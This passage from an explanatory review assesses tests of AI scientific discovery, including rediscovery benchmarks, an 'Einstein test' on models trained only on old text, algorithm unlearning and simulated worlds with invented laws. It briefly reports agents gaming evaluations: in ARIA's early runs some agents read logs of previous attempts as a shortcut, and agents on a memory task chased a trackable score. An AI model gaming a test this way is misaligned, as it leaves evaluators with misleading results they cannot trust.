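| Low-rank outputs | The same relations hold for new continuations | 92.6% | 13.9% |
| Low-rank outputs | Using the structure to predict or generate text | 18.5% | 5.6% |
| Memory | Gradual forgetting in linear networks | 60.5% | 33.3% |
| Memory | Sudden forgetting in nonlinear networks | 7.4% | 3.7% |
| Memory | Trade-offs when capacity is limited | 53.7% | 0% |

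Agents were good at detecting that a phenomenon existed but much worse at explaining or using it. They never established, for example, that the puzzle-solving network plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from their targets at the same time. On the memory task, they often tried to improve the networks' performance, which they could track with a number, and paid less attention to how forgetting works.

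The near-perfect scores for the existence of low-rank structure are less impressive than they look, because the agents were asked directly whether such structure exists and every system recovered at least 86% of the findings in that row. Station's advantage is in the second row, where the agents had to think of the next question themselves.

Removing the supervisor and the self-assessments together reduced Station's score on the planning task from 75.8% to 57.9%. That is still about three times the best competing score of 19.2%, so most of Station's lead on this task came from something else, which Du and Chung don't claim to have identified. Station differs from the other systems in both its mixture of models and its organisation. Du and Chung also didn't remove the two features separately or test their removal on other tasks.

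### What counts as a part

A recovery rate depends on how the testers divide up a paper. Two of the four findings about signs of a plan are that the information is in a particular component of the network and that it can be extracted by reading one location at a time. These findings describe where and how the original researchers looked. An agent that finds the plan by a similar route will probably recover several of the 11 parts at once, so the parts are not all separate discoveries.

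Du and Chung reduced the risk of bias by fixing the lists in advance and publishing them. One of the researchers who wrote the planning paper also scored six reports without knowing which system had produced them, and agreed with the AI judge on 64 of 66 decisions. Chung himself co-wrote that paper. An independent group might have divided the same paper differently, though this doesn't make the scores wrong.

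An informal test on AI safety papers in 2026 shows how much the highest achievable score can depend on which papers are chosen. The test gave language models only the headline claims of four papers and let them propose up to 64 further experiments. Together, the models proposed all eight withheld experiments from one paper but only two of seven from another. Five of those seven concerned one training technique that the headline claim gave little reason to think of. Scores varied more between papers than between models. A score based on three papers, like Station's, could therefore change a lot if three others were chosen.

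Station's scoring also differs from FIRE-Bench's in measuring only recall. An 8,000-word report can contain many claims, and a false one lowers the score only if it contradicts a finding on the list. The report instructions also allow the agent to omit negative results unless they are important to the main story. In terms of the survivor argument, the 62.7% estimates how often the system reaches right ideas (T) but gives almost no information about how often it backs wrong ones (F).

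Du and Chung collected some evidence about the agents' judgment by asking one of the planning paper's authors to rate 24 of the agents' research proposals that did not overlap with its findings. The rater gave 75% of them a score of 1 or 2 out of 5, saying that they focused on minor details that would reveal little about the main question. This is one person's opinion, and someone who has written a paper on a question may undervalue other approaches to it. Still, these proposals came from the task on which the system recovered 75.8% of the known findings, so a system can score high on rediscovery and still propose many unpromising ideas.

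### Two tasks without a reference paper

Du and Chung also ran Station on two questions without choosing a paper to score it against. The first was about subliminal learning, in which a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a preference for cats, generates sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers acquires the same trait. The student learns through a small add-on to the model, and a setting called rank determines how much the add-on can learn.

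The agents found that the trait transferred best at intermediate ranks. Other researchers reported the same pattern in a paper that appeared after the models' knowledge cutoffs, so the agents could hardly have remembered it. But, as Du and Chung acknowledge, Lawrence Feng then showed in July 2026 that the pattern disappears when researchers adjust the learning rate for each rank and use enough data. A time-sliced test would have counted the agents' match with the later paper as a success, even though the pattern was at least partly a product of the training settings.

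A second result has held up better. The agents found that training only the early layers of the student restored the transfer at a high rank where it had failed, and Du and Chung know of no earlier report of this. They checked it with five animals. For eagles, the student's preference was 2.8% when they trained all the layers and 64.8% when they trained only the early ones. A system that did well at rediscovery therefore also produced a new finding, and the follow-up experiments support it.

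The other open question was why models that interpret images sometimes describe things that are not there. The agents found that halving the output of one component in the last two layers raised one model's score from 28 to 35 correct answers out of 40. A paper released after the cutoffs describes a similar method. But when Du and Chung tried the change on 1,000 other examples, the same model improved only from 88.4% to 89.2%. Three other models gained between 1.2 and 12.7 percentage points. The method seems to work, but the first test greatly exaggerated its effect on that model.

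These results show that a system with a good rediscovery score can produce at least one new finding that survives further checks, but they don't show that the score predicts such findings. Du and Chung ran each open task once, searched the output themselves for interesting findings, and reported those that were new or matched concurrent work. They don't say how many findings they rejected, so there is no success rate to compare with the 62.7%.

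They also report no results for Codex Multiagent-v2 or AI Scientist-v2 on the two open tasks. Those systems recovered about a quarter to a third as much as Station on the known findings. If all three systems had worked on the open tasks, and reviewers had checked every claim without knowing which system made it, the results would have shown whether the systems that rediscovered less also made fewer new findings.

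## The Einstein test and models trained only on old text

The models used in FIRE-Bench and Station had trained on a large share of published science, so testers could withhold only recent findings from them. The most famous discoveries, such as relativity, can't be used in these tests because they appear many times in a modern model's training data. In IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), a transcript of a discussion held that February, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis suggests training a model with a knowledge cutoff of 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis said that current systems clearly couldn't do this and that he expected it to take a few more years.

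Hassabis offers this as a test of artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of people. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) quotes him as saying that passing would qualify a system as general intelligence. Whether a pass would also predict new discoveries depends on how testers run the test.

### The protocol

Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025), in *The Einstein Test*, had already proposed a detailed procedure. They would start with breakthroughs in physics and mathematics, where experts can check whether an answer is formally equivalent to the historical one. They leave out discoveries made by chance, such as penicillin, and by exhaustive search, for which their example is the periodic table. The test has six steps:

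1. The developers describe their system and how they will train it, and an expert committee checks the plan for bias.
2. The committee reveals which breakthrough it has chosen. The developers may not tune the system for it.
3. The committee collects all the data available before the breakthrough and excludes everything later.
4. The developers train the system on this collection, and the committee checks that nothing in the training points towards the solution.
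5. The system receives questions that were unsolved at the time. Historians of science help to word them so that they don't presuppose the answer.
6. A separate team supplies the results of any experiment the system asks for, provided that scientists of the period could have done it. The system may also design new apparatus, but the team can refuse an experiment that costs far more than the original discovery did.

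The run ends when the system believes it has succeeded, asserts a wrong answer, or gives up.

Benrimoh and colleagues worry most about a "guiding hand", meaning anything in the training or the questions that nudges the system towards the solution. They would not even let the system know that a specific answer exists. This improves on the question about cf-PICIs and on FIRE-Bench's questions, which all imply that there is something to find.

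Writing a test question that doesn't give away part of the theory is also hard. One question proposed as suitable asks the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But Zahavy (2026) recounts in *LLMs can't jump* that Einstein introduced this concept to illustrate his new account of time. A system given the question would already know one of the theory's strangest conclusions.

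Letting the system give up is less useful than it sounds, because every question in the test has an answer. Giving up always counts as a failure, so a system that never gives up loses nothing. The committee could fix this by including questions from the same period that are still unsolved, or by ending some of the collections decades before the answer was within reach.

A committee applying the rule about wrong answers would have ended Einstein's attempt at general relativity in 1913, two years before he succeeded. That year, he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a draft of the theory. They had found almost the right mathematical description of curved spacetime but dropped it because they mistakenly concluded that it didn't reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. Einstein replaced it with incorrect equations and at first believed that only details remained.

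### What the cutoff date gives away

Hassabis's choice of 1911 makes the test easier than it appears. In 1907, while finishing a review article on relativity, Einstein realised that a person falling freely from a roof would not feel any gravity, which he later called the happiest thought of his life. This led him to the equivalence principle, which says that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally. He included the idea in the article, so a complete library ending in 1911 would contain it.

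A system with that library would still have to realise that gravity is the curvature of spacetime, choose the right mathematics and find the field equations. But a test of whether a machine can reach the equivalence principle itself would need a library that ends in 1906.

Special relativity, Einstein's theory of 1905, has the same problem. By then the physicist Hendrik Lorentz had published equations relating the measurements of observers in relative motion. According to Zahavy, earlier physicists such as Henri Poincaré treated the altered time in these equations as fictitious, and Einstein's radical step was to say that it was simply time. A model with a cutoff just before Einstein's paper would have the equations and need to reinterpret them, while a model with a cutoff in 1890 would also have to find them.

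A committee that ends its collection of text just before a breakthrough ensures that the ingredients needed for the discovery already exist, whereas in open research nobody knows whether they do.

### Why testers can't just disguise the question

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) warn in *Time Machine Experiments* that telling a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date, such as 1911, does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when its connection to the question is indirect. Otherwise, such instructions would be a convenient way to avoid the expense of training a model from scratch.

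Removing the names does not always work either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment with a language model of 20 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The model had to choose which of two rival explanations reinterpreted existing knowledge, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers tested three real scientific disputes and two invented ones, with 12 repeats of each. They first used the real names, then changed every name but kept the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data, and then removed those statistics too.

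| Choice | Real names | Names changed | Names changed, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented disputes | 83% | 25% | 38% |

Overall, the model scored 87% with the real names but 48% and 53% without them. Relativity was the exception and is an especially poor choice for a disguised test, because the expression 1/√(1 − v²) is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. Excluding relativity, the score with changed names and statistics was about 35%. The results suggest that this model succeeded by recognising the episodes, though the model is small by current standards and the experiment covered only five cases.

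Researchers could also try to remove the knowledge from a modern model after training, but training a model only on old text is more direct.

### Michael Hla's GPT-1900

Michael Hla tried a small version of the test in 2026, in a project called Machina Mirabilis. His model, GPT-1900, has about 3.3 billion parameters. He trained it on about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text he described as pre-1900, after filtering out anachronisms. He then trained it further on physics texts and example conversations.

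Hla then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's highly scored answers more likely. According to his description of one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model received evidence about the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), the radiation from hot objects, or radioactive decay, and had to work out why nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain it. This task requires much less than the Einstein test, because an answer can explain why the old theory fails without providing a new one. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and a later version scored higher. He published the model from training step 385, where its evaluation score peaked, which tends to make the result look better than it is.

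The prompts in his test also supplied much of the solution. They listed the observations and the classical assumptions, and the model had to identify which assumption fails. This made an open problem close to a multiple-choice question. A model choosing at random from five listed assumptions would be right 20% of the time. Part of the difficulty in 1905 was noticing that a single universal time was an assumption.

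Hla also reran the test without the assumptions, which makes it fairer. But a list of observations picked by someone who knows modern physics is still a strong hint, like the columns BACON's programmers picked for it. Physicists in 1900 had many puzzling results and did not know which would overthrow classical physics and which came from faulty experiments.

The old theory was wrong in every example on the card, so training could teach a model to blame the theory whenever an observation conflicts with it. That habit would have misled astronomers in the 1840s, when Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. The cause was an undiscovered planet, Neptune, not a flaw in the theory. Astronomers later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan did not exist and Newton's theory was at fault. A test that included Mercury but not Uranus would reward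 a model for always rejecting Newton's theory. In terms of the survivor argument, it would raise T and hide a high F.

The later training and the judging used modern language models, which is another way modern knowledge could have helped the model trained on old text. A judge trained on quantum theory may give higher scores to answers that vaguely resemble it. If those scores guide the training, they can lead the model to favour such ideas even if its data contains no modern physics text.

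Some later text did enter the training data. According to the description of *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, a stricter version, the standard model trained on 22 billion tokens "includes some post-1900 data". The version that scored 0.58 started from a model trained on 22 billion tokens, so its data probably included later text too. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, which Hla describes as the foundation for the physics reasoning models, had further training on physics texts from before 1905. Those five years matter because at the end of 1900 Max Planck introduced the idea that matter exchanges energy with radiation in fixed amounts, and Einstein's 1905 explanation of the photoelectric effect builds on it. Hla also trained *GPT-1905*, which was exposed to Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory, according to its description. This disclosure lets a tester see which part of the discovery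 remains to be made.

### Larger models and the search for leaks

Other projects produced two larger historical models in 2026. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a corpus of 54 billion tokens of text published between 1700 and 1913.

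Levine and colleagues call models of this kind "contamination-free by construction", but also report leaks in their own model, Talkie. It could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of the laws he signed. It can also give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had used a program to remove documents containing anachronistic phrases, but it missed some.

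Later text can get into the training data when a library catalogue gives a modern document the wrong date, or when an old book has a new introduction or footnotes. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and editorial notes from their corpus. Levine and colleagues found that training on text from conventional scanning software was only 30% as efficient as training on text transcribed by people, because the software made so many errors. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Modern AI transcription is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts that are not on the page.

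Teaching a model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern ideas. Talkie's developers took their first training examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used one Claude model to judge Talkie's answers and another to generate practice conversations. An earlier version of Talkie wrote in listicles after this training. Luo and colleagues used a stricter method, in which every word in their example answers, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this", had to come from the old passage the answer was based on.

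To look for leaks, both teams measured how surprising each model found descriptions of historical events. The measure is bits per byte:

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / length of the text in bytes

If a model's surprise at a 100-byte description rises from 1.0 to 1.2 bits per byte, the probability it assigns to the text falls by a factor of about a million. Luo and colleagues compiled 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and found that the historical models' surprise was higher for events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's surprise stayed fairly flat over time. Talkie's surprise also rose, most clearly for events in the 1950s and 1960s.

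This is good evidence that the cutoffs have a large effect, but it doesn't show that a model is free of leaks that would spoil the Einstein test. Levine and colleagues also want to use surprise to study how well a model anticipates the future. Low surprise at an event from 1936 may mean that the model predicted it well or that it was trained on text about it. Luo and colleagues' second check is less ambiguous. They ask the model to say what an event was and give its year, and a correct year for an event after the cutoff is a strong sign of a leak. But both checks use well-known events. A single footnote about curved spacetime could spoil a test on general relativity more than a whole book about the First World War, yet it would hardly change the average.

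The cutoffs don't suit Hassabis's version of the test either. Talkie's corpus extends well past 1915, so its developers suggest other targets, including Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation and a 1942 patent for photocopying. TypewriterLM's corpus runs to 1913, the year of Einstein and Grossmann's draft. But both corpora are almost entirely in English, and Einstein published his main papers in German. TypewriterLM's only dedicated collection of scientific papers makes up 0.13% of its text. The protocol requires all the knowledge available at the time, and a model trained on much less might fail because it hadn't read the relevant work rather than because it lacked the ability.

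### What failure would mean

GPT-1900's limitations are weak evidence about larger models. Luo and colleagues compared several models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice questions from school science exams. Most questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25% right.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
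| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

On the harder questions, GPT-1900 did no better than guessing. Some of the gap between models trained on old text and those trained on modern text comes from the tests, which are in modern English and about modern topics. When Levine and colleagues removed anachronistic questions from their own tests, the difference between Talkie and an otherwise identical model trained on web text shrank by about half. Still, nobody would expect a model that guesses at school science questions to discover relativity, and we would learn nothing from its failure about what more capable models can do.

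Small models have also failed at a much simpler discovery. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested whether models about the size of GPT-2 could arrive at the concept of zero from arithmetic. The models failed without examples that used zero, whether or not they had earlier been trained on language. They improved substantially after tens or hundreds of such examples, and language training roughly halved the number they needed.

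The supply of old text limits how big historical models can get. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A cutoff of 1911 would leave less. Another difficulty is that the Einstein test requires a model to write its own answers. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language writing of 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best at assigning high probability to authentic answers, but could not compete with commercial models at writing answers.

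Benrimoh and colleagues accept that a system could fail when trained on the data available in 1905 and still make discoveries when trained on today's. But they argue that people become experts from far less text than AI systems use, so at least some systems capable of great discoveries should manage with the smaller amount. That may be true of future systems, but if current ones depend on huge amounts of text, the Einstein test can only assess weakened versions of them.

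### Can a language model make Einstein's leap?

Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, expects language models to fail however large they are. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds a general rule in many observations. Deduction works out what follows from premises. Abduction invents an explanation for something puzzling. His argument about general relativity has four steps:

1. Induction could not have produced the theory, because the data gave almost no reason to replace Newton's. Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly, and astronomers blamed it on Vulcan.
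2. Deduction could not have produced it either, because it needs premises such as the equivalence principle and cannot supply them.
3. Einstein found the principle by abduction, imagining what a person would feel while falling or inside an accelerating box.
4. Language models have no physical experience to imagine with, so they cannot make this leap.

The first two steps are fairly convincing, and they explain why success at BACON's kind of task would be little evidence of success at this one. The last step is much weaker. Einstein used physical imagination to reach the principle, but that may not be the only way to reach it. Zahavy himself says that ARC-AGI, a well-known set of visual puzzles, requires abduction from two to five examples, and solving those puzzles doesn't require a body. He replies that the puzzles leave out the physical simulation that guided Einstein, and suggests giving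 AI systems simulated worlds in which they can intervene, for example by cutting the cable of a lift. Such worlds might well help, but that doesn't show that a model without one must fail.

His argument leads to a useful prediction. He thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's physical assumptions. If he is right, a capable model should do far better when its training text includes the equivalence principle, so testers should compare results from the 1911 version with results from a 1906 version. A pass on the 1911 version alone would not weaken his main claim.

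Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, agree that AI is missing something, but they think it is judgment rather than creativity. They find that AI has produced new predictions and formulas in physics, but no discovery that rests on a new principle or mathematical framework. As evidence that models can be creative, they cite unexpected ideas in recent mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic models. They argue that novel ideas are easy to produce and that the hard part is judging which are worth the effort. Physicists rarely write down how they make that judgment, so models have little to learn it from.

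Testers could help separate the two views by giving a model a library ending in 1906 and 100 candidate principles, including the equivalence principle, and asking it which to pursue. The model should do well if coming up with the idea is the bottleneck, but should still struggle if Shalyt and colleagues are right. If they are right, the Einstein test is less informative about discovery in general, because the committee makes part of the judgment for the system by choosing the question.

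Shalyt and colleagues also want AI systems to hold on to unpopular ideas for years, as Einstein did. This advice reflects survivorship bias too, since people remember the obsessions that paid off. Einstein spent most of his last thirty years looking for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism and never found one that worked.

### From one breakthrough to the next

Benrimoh and colleagues argue that a system that passed the test would match humanity's greatest intellectual achievements and therefore "have the potential to surpass them". This is reasonable as a claim about potential. A system that derived relativity without hints, from text containing no trace of the theory, would have done something that no current rediscovery test comes close to measuring, and it would be odd to expect nothing new from it. But passing would not show how often the system would succeed at making new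 discoveries. Einstein spent decades on a false lead after making two discoveries of this kind.

General relativity is also in the test because it prevailed over rival theories. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a different theory of gravity while Einstein was working on his. It was compatible with special relativity and simpler than general relativity, but it predicted that gravity does not bend light. Astronomers did not measure the bending until 1919. A system that proposed Nordström's theory from a 1911 library would fail the test, even though the theory was respectable physics. The protocol does at least discourage listing many theories in the hope that one is right, because asserting a wrong answer ends the run.

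Very few discoveries resemble relativity. The protocol's rules exclude penicillin, and its initial limit to physics and mathematics would also exclude fish oil for Raynaud's disease and the spread of cf-PICIs. Much of science is like this, with a modest idea that needs a messy experiment. The defence is that the test is meant for the highest level of discovery, and that a committee can add other fields later. Benrimoh and colleagues think that passing even one challenge would be remarkable and passing five or ten extraordinary. But five or ten famous cases from physics and mathematics would still be a small and unusual sample, and a system that failed all of them might be very useful in a hospital laboratory.

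Shalyt and colleagues suggest that if systems passed such tests but produced no comparable advances in the real world, the remaining theories might be too complicated, or impossible to test with available experiments. The obstacle would then be physics rather than AI. That is possible, but hints in the historical tests would produce the same pattern, so investigators would have to rule them out before drawing any conclusion about physics.

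Benrimoh and colleagues do propose to check whether success on the test carries over to new discoveries. In a second phase, only the systems that passed would train on all current knowledge and work on open problems, first in physics and mathematics and then in areas such as medicine and politics. This is the right kind of follow-up, but as with Station's open tasks, the committee would also need results from systems that had done badly on the known findings.

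## Unlearned algorithms and invented physical laws

Models trained only on old text can't have memorised relativity, but they also do poorly on school science questions. The alternative is to stop a capable modern model from answering from memory. Researchers have tried training the model to forget the answer, rewording the question so the model doesn't recognise it, and inventing a world whose laws aren't in any book.

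### Making a model forget an algorithm

Unlearning is extra training that suppresses one piece of a model's knowledge while trying to leave the rest intact. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied it to 20 famous algorithms, one at a time, then tested whether the model could reinvent each one. One was Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest routes from a starting point to every other point in a network. It repeatedly picks the unvisited point nearest the start and checks whether going through that point gives a shorter route to any of the point's neighbours.

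The researchers used three open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain: two versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters and Gemma-4-12B, with 12 billion. They first trained each model on about 3,000 examples to answer questions about the algorithm as if it had never heard of it. They then used reinforcement learning, with another language model as judge, and rewarded an answer only if it was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm. During this stage, every answer began with the words "Okay, I remember it:", so a model could not succeed by only learning to open with a refusal.

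After this training, on average, 90% to 96% of the models' answers to test questions revealed no knowledge of the forgotten algorithm. Each model then received a programming problem that the algorithm would solve, along with a speed requirement. It could run code and had up to 20 rounds to submit a solution, with feedback from a copy of itself after each failure. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, averaged over the 20 algorithms, with 128 attempts at each.

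| Model | Before unlearning, no hint | After, no hint | After, general hint | After, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0% | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3% | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

Without hints, the models together recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms. All 11 were among the 12 that a programming website rated as easier. No model recovered any of the six rated as harder or either of the two without a rating. Feedback made the models succeed more often, but did not help them recover any additional algorithms. Qwen3-4B-Thinking recovered ten with or without it.

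With the general hint, each model recovered three more algorithms, and with step-by-step hints the two stronger models recovered all 20. But the hints reveal much of the solution. For Dijkstra's algorithm, even the general hint includes the main idea, which is to pick the closest unvisited point and use it to update its neighbours. The step-by-step results therefore measure how well a model can turn a description into code. They are useful mainly for checking that unlearning did not destroy the models' ability to program.

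The question without hints is not free of hindsight either, because it states the speed to aim for. Strassen's algorithm multiplies two n × n grids of numbers. The ordinary method takes about n³ steps, and until Volker Strassen published his method in 1969, nobody knew that a smaller exponent was possible. The task asks for n raised to the power log₂ 7, which is about 2.81. If a method splits each grid into quarters and then does k multiplications of half-sized grids, its number of steps grows as

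n^(log₂ k).

The obvious way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications, and applying it recursively to larger matrices gives a running time proportional to n³. A mathematically alert solver who sees an exponent of log₂ 7 would therefore look for a method that takes seven, but none of the three models found one.

In one failed attempt to rediscover Dijkstra's algorithm, the model kept submitting a slower method and, in the last round, suggested that the speed requirement might be a mistake. That suggestion was wrong, but it could have been right on an open problem.

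### Whether the recovery rate is an upper limit

Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper limit on how often the models could have invented the algorithms without seeing them, because some knowledge may survive unlearning. The results for Dijkstra's algorithm suggest that some did. The models still revealed it in 18% to 28% of their test answers, more than for almost any other algorithm, and the two stronger models recovered it in 56% and 88% of attempts. In one successful run, the model wrote that it could reach the required speed "if we don't use a heap". A heap is a way of storing data that programmers often use in Dijkstra's algorithm, so the model seems to have been choosing between versions of an algorithm that unlearning was meant to remove.

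The reward used for unlearning could also have lowered the rate. The judge withheld it whenever a model correctly stated the algorithm's central mechanism, even when presented as a fresh derivation. This may have taught the models to avoid the idea, and a model that has learned to avoid an idea will do worse at reinventing it than one that has never encountered it. The programming problems were not part of the unlearning data, which reduces but does not remove this risk.

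Unlearning also weakened other abilities. After Gemma-4-12B unlearned an algorithm that reverses a text transformation used in data compression, its score on a maths competition fell from 82.2% to 45.6%. Its failure to recover the algorithm may partly reflect this general loss of ability. But Qwen3-4B-Thinking kept almost all its maths ability after unlearning the same algorithm and still failed to recover it, so a general loss of ability can't fully explain the failures. Neither Qwen model could solve the Strassen task without a hint even before unlearning, so unlearning did not cause those failures.

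A model that had never seen these algorithms could therefore have a lower or higher success rate than the one measured. The drop from about 80% to about a third is still strong evidence that most of the stronger models' original success depended on already knowing the algorithm.

### Blocking the name

Zhao and colleagues also tried leaving the model's knowledge intact and blocking the tokens that begin the names of the target algorithm and other algorithms. A model could still describe Dijkstra's algorithm or write it in code, but it couldn't call it "Dijkstra". Blocking tokens doesn't require retraining, so they could include two larger models.

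| Model | Usual success | Names blocked | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% | 57.9% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3% | 48.9% | 39% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 93.8% | 75.9% | 19% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.6% | 77.8% | 21% |

Some of the fall occurs because the blocked tokens also appear in ordinary words. The list for Dijkstra's algorithm, for example, includes "Short". But the same blocks reduced scores on general programming and maths tests by only 3.7 and 6.0 percentage points, compared with 23.2 points on the algorithms, so the names seem to help the models retrieve the methods. This fits the earlier experiment, in which a small model could choose the right side of most scientific disputes only when it saw the real names.

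The larger models lost less, but this doesn't show that they reinvented the algorithms. They may have known the algorithms well enough to produce them without the name. Only unlearning the algorithms, or testing a model that never saw them, could distinguish these explanations, and Zhao and colleagues did not unlearn anything in the larger models.

### AInstein's reworded problems

Changing the question takes less work than changing the model. In a NeurIPS abstract, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues describe turning landmark discoveries into puzzles that omit the vocabulary of their fields, so that a model has to reconstruct the solution instead of reciting it.

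Their full study, *AInstein* (2025), uses recent papers instead of landmarks. It covers 1,214 papers accepted by the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. One language model uses each paper's abstract to state the problem without the solution. A second model, which can't search the literature, sees only this statement and proposes a method. It revises the method in response to its own criticism and another model's. A judge then rates whether the proposal would solve the problem and how closely it matches the paper's own solution.

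The best solver was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. When it also wrote the problem statements and acted as outside critic, 83.8% of its proposals scored at least 4 out of 5, the lenient standard for a rediscovery. Only 19.1% of the same proposals met the strict standard, a score of 5, which meant that the proposed method was functionally equivalent to the original. As with Co-Scientist's answer about cf-PICIs, the rediscovery rate depends heavily on how much detail has to match.

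Mishra and colleagues are more interested in the proposals that did not match. Under the strict standard, the judge rated 59.4% of them as valid and different from the original. The researchers conclude that models are better at finding new solutions than at exactly rediscovering old ones. If so, rediscovery tests would underestimate the models. But the judge was GPT-OSS-120B itself. With Qwen3-235B as the judge, the strict rediscovery rate hardly changed, at 17.9%, while the share of valid new solutions fell to 14.8%. Qwen3-235B rated more of the proposals successful overall, so the drop was not due to a harsher judge.

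The lenient figures also appear to overlap. The first judge counted 83.8% of proposals as rediscoveries and 74.5% as valid new solutions, so if both are shares of all the proposals, at least 58% were counted as both rediscovered and new. Nobody in the study ran the proposed methods, so "valid" means that a language model judged the description convincing. In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the published abstracts 17 times out of 18.

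The problems are also less well disguised than the description of them as puzzles suggests. One published problem is how an "online RL agent" can avoid "catastrophic forgetting", both standard terms in machine learning. Another, about reconstructing 3D surfaces, requires a solution that adapts to the local surface and supports unbiased sampling. Both competing systems then proposed a new sampling scheme and a component that adapts to the local surface. A language model had rated the problem statements as leaking little of the solution, but the person or model writing such a statement knows the solution and can list requirements that point towards it.

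The design also cannot rule out that the models recalled ideas from their training data. Mishra and colleagues chose models with knowledge cutoffs before the conference's submission deadline, but researchers often post drafts before they submit them, and many of a paper's ideas circulate even earlier.

They also had an unusual chance to address the survivor argument. The conference rejected 5,014 of its 11,663 submissions, and authors withdrew another 2,946. The study used only accepted papers. A rejected paper is not necessarily a false lead, but including some would have shown whether the judge also calls a proposal valid when it matches an idea that human reviewers rejected.

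### Worlds with invented rules

Nobody can remember a law that someone has just made up. Rowstron and Chadha (2026) used this idea in *An AI Scientist Benchmark* at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. They built five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world follows about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth.

An agent system called Albert explores each world with three to six simulated instruments. One agent makes the first observations. Another then proposes hypotheses and experiments, a third picks one to test, and a fourth carries out the experiment. The last three repeat these steps for up to 24 hours, until the system submits its theory. Unlike FIRE-Bench's agents, Albert can't make progress by recalling a published result.

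Rowstron and Chadha keep the rules secret so that future models don't train on them. They report these results for two of the models they ran in Albert:

| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | All but one | All |
| Chemistry | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | At most 3 of 5 in each | At most 3 of 5 in each |

The last three worlds included some rules that no model found. Scores had risen considerably over the six months before the test, so these figures from June 2026 are probably out of date. Even so, GPT-5.5 found five rules of an unfamiliar chemistry by experiment, which casts doubt on the strongest sceptical claim, that language models can only repeat or slightly modify rules they have seen before.

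The scores are somewhat inflated. Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times in each world and kept the best run. A model that finds all the rules in 30% of its runs would do so at least once in three runs 66% of the time. They also don't subtract marks for false claims, so, as they point out, a model that finds three rules and invents two others gets the same score as one that finds three and claims no others.

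ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) warns that worlds built with the help of language models may give language models an unfair advantage. A model asked to invent strange laws will probably draw on ideas that are common in its training data, and another model trained on similar text may find those ideas easy to guess. In early runs, some agents also tried to take a shortcut by reading the logs of previous attempts, until Rowstron and Chadha isolated the runs from one another.

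### The alloy task

Rowstron and Chadha describe only one simulation in detail, Alloy, in which the agent has to design a material. The agent specifies each mixture with 40 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each ingredient. Each experiment returns estimates of the mixture's conductivity, hardness, heat resistance and corrosion resistance. The first 15 experiments carry no penalty, but each one after that lowers the score.

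The estimates contain random errors, but the final score uses the true values, so some mixtures look better than they are. Suppose an agent measures 100 equally good mixtures once each, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 5 points. The best reading will on average be about 12.5 points too high. An agent that submits that mixture straight away will score lower than expected, but measuring it again would probably reveal the error. Very few of the tests discussed so far include ideas that look good and are known to be bad.

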